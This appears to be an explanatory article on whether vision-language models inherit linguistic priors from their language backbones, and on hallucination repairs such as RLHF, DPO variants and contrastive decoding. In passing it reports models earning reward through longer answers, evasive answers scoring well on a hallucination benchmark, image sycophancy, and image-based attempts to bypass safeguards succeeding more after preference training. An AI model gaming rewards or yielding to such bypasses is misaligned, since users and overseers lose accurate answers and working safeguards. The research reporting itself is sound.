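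Gideoni and colleagues have weaker evidence for the familiar failures. They trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in the encoder. Models whose encoders better matched the backbone tended to score higher on four difficult visual tests, including Vo and colleagues' altured images. The match had almost no relation to scores on two tests of visual reasoning, so it wasn't just a sign of a better model overall. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that improving the match would reduce the failures.

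All 37 models in the experiment started from the same backbone and received the same image training, yet they differed in how often they miscounted legs and stripes, so inheritance from the backbone can't be the only cause of those errors.

### Swapping one part at a time

The most direct test of inheritance would change only the backbone. Suppose that for the beach photograph, one backbone gives "volleyball" odds of 99 to 1 over "soccer" and another gives 9 to 1, while the evidence in the image favours "soccer" by 50 to 1. If these expectations survive image training, the finished models will give "volleyball" probabilities of 66% and 15%, respectively. If the image training data determine the expectation, the two models should end up with similar probabilities.

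A good backbone can make up for poor visual features, so comparing total errors wouldn't be enough. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that in three models with CLIP encoders, the backbone largely recovered what was lost when researchers blocked the exchange of information between patches in the encoder. A new backbone might therefore reduce errors even if its expectations are no weaker. To support inheritance, each model's mistakes would have to follow the expectations its own backbone showed on text before any image training.

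One test would be to build two vision-language models, one on a base language model and one on its instruction-tuned version. The two backbones share their pretraining, so a fault from pretraining should appear in both models, and a fault from post-training mainly in the one built on the tuned backbone. The image data would need to contain as little assistant-style text as possible, because such text could teach the same fault to the model built on the base backbone.

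In an experiment close to a full swap, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) paired each of three encoders with each of two small language models, Llama 1B and Qwen 1.5B, and trained only the connector. The encoders ranked in the same order with both language models. On POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects in an image, the models were also least biased towards one answer when they used the best encoder.

That bias changed with the encoder while the language model's weights stayed the same, even though it might look inherited from the language model. Bayes' rule would predict this change, because an expectation has more influence when the visual evidence is weaker. The experiment doesn't show whether each language model's own expectations carried over, so it is better evidence for the encoder's role than against the language model's.

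### Training on images and text from the start

Natively multimodal models learn from images and text together, usually from the beginning of pretraining, so they have no text-only backbone to inherit from. If inherited weights cause the failures, these models should have weaker linguistic priors than models built on a language model. If the statistics of human text cause them, the priors should be about as strong, because native models learn from that text too. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), for example, 70% of the training sequences were text-only, and the models had to predict only text.

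Several experiments varied when images enter training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on a trillion tokens each, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text only. The later the images came, the worse the models did at most visual tasks. But the model that got images last also received only a fifth as much image training as the one that had them from the start, which could explain the result.

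In a second experiment in the same study, every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after the text-only phase. Models with a longer text-only phase had less activity in the layers reserved for images, and gave less weight to the image when processing text. The study calls this "vision laziness" and attributes it to reliance on language priors. The measurements show that these models use the image less, but they don't show what the models rely on instead.

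Brown and colleagues withheld images for the first 25% to 75% of training while keeping the number of image examples the same, and average scores on visual questions clearly fell. This is fairly strong evidence that a long text-only phase can itself make a model worse at using images.

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found a more mixed pattern in smaller models trained on the same 56 billion tokens in different orders. The table compares models that saw images from the start of training with models that saw them only at the end.

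| Model size | Caption loss, from the start | Caption loss, at the end | Score on visual test MME, from the start | Score on MME, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.149 | 0.990 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| 1 billion | 0.966 | 0.871 | 0.706 | 0.684 |

Training on images late gave a lower loss on captions, but timing had no consistent effect on the three visual benchmarks. One reason may be that a model can predict captions better just by learning their style, which it would learn very well from an uninterrupted run of captions at the end of training. That final run also ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Brown and colleagues instruction-tuned their models before testing them and Liew and colleagues didn't, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

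Liew and colleagues also report an answer bias in a 1-billion-parameter model with no inherited backbone, trained on images from the start. When they scored its direct answers, it sometimes favoured "yes" for everything, sometimes "no", and on multiple-choice questions it could settle on a single letter. This bias concerns the form of answers, unlike the expectation that a chicken has two legs, but it shows that a model can acquire a strong prior without a text-only phase.

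Expectations about the world probably also survive native training. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that adding up to 75 billion tokens of image data to 250 billion tokens of text left average scores on 16 text benchmarks about the same. Models that learn text this well have presumably also learned from it which things are likely.

Gemini allows a rougher comparison. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists it among the models that receive images from the beginning of training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that did poorly on Vo and colleagues' altered images. If the description applies to that version, a model can make these errors without a text-only backbone. We can't tell whether such a backbone would have made Gemini's expectations stronger, because nobody outside Google can retrain it.

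Some developers disclose how their models process images. According to Brown and colleagues, Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch together with the backbone, recent models from Google's Gemma family and from Thinking Machines Lab have no separate encoder, and Meta's Muse Glimmer keeps a pretrained encoder unchanged. These descriptions of the encoder don't identify which models are native, because a model without a pretrained encoder could still start from a text-only backbone.

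The timing experiments partly support the case for inheritance, since a backbone trained for a long time on text alone before seeing images seems to use images less. They give much less support to the claim that native training removes linguistic priors. Training matched native and bootstrapped models on the same data, then testing both on images of five-legged dogs, would directly measure whether it does.

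### Sound and robot control

If expectations pass through the backbone's weights, they should also affect models that process sound. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) connected images, video and audio to unchanged language models and identified the weights that mattered most for each kind of input. They measured the overlap between two kinds of input by dividing the number of weights important for both by the number important for at least one.

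Shukor and Cord selected either 50% or 70% of a model's weights to keep for each set of inputs. The weights selected for a set of visual questions and a set of audio clips had an overlap of 0.67, almost the same as for two sets of visual questions (0.69). Random selections would have an overlap of about 0.33 if 50% of the weights were kept, or 0.54 if 70% were kept. In most cases, performance fell only slightly when the model processed one kind of input with the weights selected for another.

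Sound passes through much of the same network as text and images, so a speech model could inherit errors from its language-model backbone, but this doesn't show that it inherits any particular error. A good test would be to give the model a recording of someone saying "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". If it transcribes the last word as "fonder", it might be following the backbone's prediction, and repeating the test with a different backbone would help confirm this.

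In robot control, PaLM-E's loss of text-generation ability is an example of forgetting, not inheritance. To test whether a robot has inherited expectations from its language model, researchers could ask it to fetch the yellow fruit from a table with a green banana and a yellow apple. Fetching the banana would suggest that it relied on the expectation that bananas are yellow.

### The case for each failure

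The evidence for inheritance is much stronger for some failures than for others.

| Failure | Evidence for inheritance from the backbone |
|---|---|
| Faults on text-only prompts when the backbone is unchanged | Demonstrated, because the same weights perform the same calculation |
| Choosing an expected word over the image | Rewording experiments support an effect of expectations, but their origin in the backbone is only plausible |
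| Miscounting altered familiar objects | Correlation with common knowledge, and the encoder also matters |
| Believing a false description | Weak, because image training could teach the same habit |
| Sycophancy about images | Weak, because the studies lack a comparison with the original backbone |
| Social stereotypes | Not established by a matched comparison |
| Ignoring a requested format | Controlled training shows a loss of the backbone's ability, so this isn't inheritance |
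| Complying with harmful requests | Before-and-after comparisons show a loss of refusals, and adding an image weakens them further |

*VTK-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models separately for reliance on misleading text and reliance on the linguistic prior. Larger models relied substantially less on misleading text, but the linguistic prior remained the main source of failure. The result is tentative because the benchmark has only 300 test items, but it suggests that the two failures have at least partly different causes.

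## Repairs to vision-language models and what they show about the cause

Each attempt to make vision-language models rely more on the image is also an experiment on why they rely on it too little. The results are hard to interpret because a repair can work without fixing the original fault. In the made-up beach example, the caption favoured "volleyball" by 9 to 1 and the image favoured "soccer" by 5 to 1, so the model chose "volleyball". Weakening the text's odds to 4 to 1 would correct the answer, but so would doubling the image's odds to 10 to 1. The corrected answer doesn't show which odds changed or which were originally at fault.

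### Human feedback about pictures

Sun and colleagues applied RLHF to LLaVA to produce LLaVA-RLHF. For about $3,000, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers in 10,000 conversations about images. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if the two tied. A reward model learned to predict these choices.

The reward model was a version of LLaVA, so it sometimes missed the hallucinations it was supposed to penalize. The researchers therefore gave it five captions of the image, or written explanations of the right answer. If an answer mentioned a dog that appeared in none of the captions, the reward model was more likely to detect the error. They also penalized long answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations, and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

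The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench measures hallucination. Higher scores are better on both, and on POPE.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's original data | 81.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 |
| With human-annotated data added | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Followed by ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
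| Followed by RLHF with captions and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers look better without reducing hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model earning reward with longer answers. The version with captions did reduce hallucination on MMHal-Bench, but it also added the penalties, so we can't tell how much the captions contributed. MMHal-Bench is also a narrow test, with only 96 questions, which the researchers designed to make an earlier LLaVA model hallucinate. They warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

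On POPE, the human-annotated data helped much more than RLHF, which suggests that the image training data was part of the problem. But most of the added data was yes-or-no questions, the same format as POPE. Adding only those questions raised the POPE score to 82.0 but cut the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to 30.4, so the model may mostly have learned to give short answers. When the researchers used their reward model to filter out 30% to 70% of LLaVA's original examples, the hallucination scores hardly changed. This suggests that faulty examples were not the main cause, unless the reward model removed the wrong ones.

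Sun and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to guess, because whoever writes the training answers doesn't know which details the model can detect. If an answer mentions a detail that the encoder misses, tuning trains the model to state it anyway. RLHF could avoid this because it scores answers the model itself produced.

The effect appears in one of their examples, a picture of a motorcycle that nobody was riding. When asked the gender of the person riding it, the original LLaVA answered that it was a woman. LLaVA-RLHF gave a better answer, that there wasn't enough information to tell, but added that the rider could be a man or a woman. It had apparently learned to hedge about the rider without detecting that there was none.

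### Training against likely mistakes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that, at the optimum of RLHF, the reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the same prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two answers. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

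$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid v,q)}\right)$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this training.

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of two men in a small boat carrying a television. The preferred description says one man is standing and the other is rowing. The rejected description says the first man is sitting and fishing, although the picture shows no fishing poles. Fishing poles are common in small boats, so a model might make this mistake by following its expectations.

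Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The table shows three ways to reduce it, using the made-up value $\beta = 0.5$.

| Probability of the preferred description | Probability of the rejected description | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Falls to 1/8 | 0.22 |
| Stays the same | Falls to 1/16 | 0.22 |
| Halves | Falls to 1/32 | 0.22 |

DPO can therefore meet its training objective while the right answer becomes less probable. In Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO), a version of DPO by Pi and colleagues, training mainly suppressed mistakes, since the probability of rejected answers fell steadily while that of preferred answers stayed fairly stable.

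BPO uses about 168,000 questions and treats their existing answers as the preferred ones. The vision-language model generates some of the rejected answers after the researchers add noise to the image features. The backbone produces others by rewriting the correct answer without seeing the image, with instructions to introduce errors that would be common in reality. If the backbone's expectations cause hallucination, these rejected answers should be good examples to train against.

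BPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's image descriptions that contained a hallucination from 45.9% to 31.9%. It also raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 31.7 to 36.8. Training on the preferred answers alone raised that score only to 33.3, so the rejected answers clearly mattered. The evidence that they had to come from noisy images is weaker. In a smaller comparison, the score was 34.3 when the rejected answers came from noisy images and 32.4 when they were the model's answers to ordinary images. This difference favours Pi and colleagues' explanation, but it is small and doesn't measure hallucination directly.

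POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, is very similar. They used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to create rejected answers by adding plausible errors to 17,000 correct ones. They then used noisy images to produce more rejected answers during training. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Source of the rejected answers | Captions that mention an absent object | POPE |
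|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8% | 85.9 |
| Noisy images | 50.4% | 85.2 |
| Errors added by GPT-4V | 39.6% | 86.0 |
| Both | 31.8% | 86.9 |

The preferred answers came from LLaVA's own instruction-tuning data, so the large drop in faulty captions didn't depend on new correct answers. By the Codex test, LLaVA was probably already capable of leaving out many of the absent objects. However, a text-only model wrote that data from captions, so some of the "correct" answers may contain hallucinations.

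Pi and colleagues attribute hallucination to a bias inherited from text pretraining, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to poor modality alignment. Their repairs are nearly the same, so the success of either one can't settle the disagreement. Two details of the POVID experiments count somewhat against inherited bias as the whole explanation. First, errors written by GPT-4V helped more than the model's own errors on noisy images, although the model's own errors should reflect its biases more closely. Second, the model's output on noisy images doesn't simply reflect what it learned from text. When a model had to continue "there are knife and" for a picture of a knife and a plate, moderate noise made "fork" more probable than "plate", but stronger noise made "pixel" the most probable word, evidently because the model was still responding to the image.

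### Comparing two images

In the boat example, both descriptions go with the same image. A model could reduce the loss by making "fishing poles" less probable in every description, including descriptions of people fishing. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, similarly warn that DPO can lead a model to learn preferences about language instead of using the image. They add a second loss, which compares the same answer under two images:

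$$L_v = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v',q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v',q)}\right)$$

Here $v'$ is a similar image from the training set. If training makes an answer twice as probable with both images, the change cancels out. To reduce this loss, the model has to make the answer more probable with the right image than with $v'$.

The gains were small. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.6% on HallusionBench, and its score on the easiest version of POPE rose from 88.1 to 88.7. Xing and colleagues also retested POVID, which raised accuracy on HallusionBench by only 0.4 points and changed each of the three POPE scores by less than 0.1. POVID therefore improved captions greatly but hardly improved answers to direct questions about images. We would expect this if the model had learned to mention fewer likely objects without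 getting better at checking whether they were there.

The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* describes several related methods. One, mDPO, also compares two images, and adds a term to stop the preferred answer from becoming less probable. CHiP, from 2025, compares answers by whole response, segment and single token, and uses cropped, rotated or noisy images. OPA-DPO, also from 2025, has GPT-4V correct the model's own answers so that the training examples stay close to what the model would write. According to the survey, there is no good way to measure the quality of altered images, and most studies test their methods in only a few areas, such as hallucination or conversation.

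The survey also describes LMM-R1, a model that got better at maths problems with images after reinforcement learning on text-only problems. As with Qwen3-VL's text-only training, an ability transferred, and a harmful expectation might not transfer in the same way.

### Comparing predictions with and without the image

Other repairs leave the model's weights unchanged and alter how the software chooses each token, a step called decoding. Contrastive decoding compares the model's normal prediction with one made under worse conditions, and favours tokens that are more probable in the normal one. *When Images Speak Louder* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called Cross-Modal Guidance (CMG).

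CMG weakens the model's access to the image by changing its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the others. In selected layers of the backbone, it removes the largest half of the attention weights that involve the image. If $p(y)$ is the normal probability of a token and $p_M(y)$ is its probability with these weights removed, the new probability is

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_M(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

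where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. To see how this works, suppose that the weakened model relies entirely on the text. In the beach example its odds for "volleyball" over "soccer" would be 9 to 1, and the normal model's odds would be 9 to 5. The corrected odds are

$$9 \times \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

CMG therefore leaves the linguistic prior unchanged and gives the visual evidence more weight. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the value Cao and colleagues used for hallucination tests, the odds for "volleyball" fall from 1.8 to 1.1, so the model still chooses it. If $\alpha$ were above about 0.37, the model would choose "soccer".

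The correction would help in the same way whether the prior was too strong or the visual evidence too weak, so its success doesn't show which was the cause. It would also make a model that already weighed the prior and the image correctly rely too much on the image.

The table shows accuracy on HallusionBench. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is an earlier method that compares predictions for clear and noisy images.

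| Model | Normal decoding | VCD | CMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.1% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 51.1% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 68.5% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 68.1% | 65.2% | 68.8% |

CMG made little difference for most models. Its largest gain was on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which rose from 65.7% to 70.5%. VCD lowered the scores of the two newer models in the table. CMG's most impressive result, on the perception part of a broad visual test called MME, is doubtful. CMG raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's score from 1,243 to 1,496, but Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, report 1,511 for the same model without CMG, so most of the gain may come from an unusually low starting score.

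Cao and colleagues tested the linguistic prior more directly. If the prior is the problem, the best comparison should be with a model that has no access to the image. When they made this comparison on Qwen2-VL 2B by removing all attention to the image, accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 60.7% to 53.8%, whereas CMG's partial removal raised it to 61.4%. They suggest that full removal disrupts the network too much for its output to be useful. That's plausible, so the result doesn't rule out the prior as the cause. But CMG's gain on this model is only about 8 of the benchmark's 1,129 questions, which isn't much support for the prior either.

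### The price of each kind of repair

Changing the decoding method requires no training, and users can switch the change off or adjust its strength for each task. But it requires access to the model's probabilities and, for CMG, its attention weights. Pi and colleagues point out that VCD runs the model twice for every token. CMG also needs two predictions.

Preference training costs more at the start, but it doesn't make answers slower. POVID took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, and BPO took about 17 hours on eight of them, or 136 processor-hours, for its smaller model. If contrastive decoding doubles the cost of each answer, BPO's training becomes the cheaper option once the model has spent about 136 hours answering questions on one such processor. (This ignores the cost of making the training pairs.)

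Changing the weights can also damage other abilities. Li and colleagues tested the released versions of LLaVA-RLHF and POVID alongside their own model, Silkie. To train Silkie, they collected answers from 12 models to about 82,000 instructions and had GPT-4V rate them for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. GPT-4V's preferences matched human judges' 76% of the time, as often as the judges agreed with each other. The table shows scores before and after preference training. MMMU is a test of academic questions with images.

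| Model | MMHal-Bench | MME perception | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 1.76 → 2.05 | 1,316 → 1,203 | 33.1 → 30.6 |
| POVID | 2.42 → 2.69 | 1,511 → 1,424 | 35.3 → 34.0 |
| Silkie | 2.89 → 3.02 | 1,439 → 1,540 | 35.9 → 37.4 |

All three hallucinated less, but only Silkie also improved on the other two tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of their data. Silkie may also have learned from GPT-4V's judgements to perceive images better, so its gains don't show that hallucination came from the prior.

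Some of the losses of LLaVA-RLHF and POVID could come from answering in the wrong format, though they look like lost knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a model always to prefer GPT-4V's answer, its MME perception score fell from 1,439 to 1,210, and they found that it often wrote detailed responses instead of following the required format.

Training against hallucination can weaken safeguards too. LLaVA-RLHF's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards with an image fell from 4.86 to 3.54. Training Silkie's base model, Qwen-VL-Chat, on all the VLFeedback data did not significantly change its safety, because few of the examples dealt with harmful requests. Training it only on the examples that did raised its score on the same measure from 2.14 to 5.31. This fits the view that a safeguard survives if developers keep training the model for it, whichever training stage it came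 from.

### Tracing a repair back to the cause

Changes in decoding, the removal of text directions from image vectors, and the internal correction that restored refusals all leave the model's weights unchanged. When one of these repairs works, it is better evidence than preference training that the model already had the information it needed. Preference training is harder to interpret because it could change the model's expectations, its use of the image, or only its style.

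A simple control would be to repeat BPO or POVID with every training image blanked out. If faulty captions became as rare as they do after training with the real images, the repair would mainly be changing the model's language habits. Researchers could also measure the model's odds of "volleyball" over "soccer" without the image, before and after the repair. If those odds stayed the same while accuracy with the image improved, the model would have learned to use the image better.

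Neither control would show whether a harmful expectation came from the backbone. To test that, researchers would have to change the backbone before any image training. For example, they could train it on text in which small boats rarely contain fishing poles, then check whether the finished model mentions fewer fishing poles that aren't in the image.
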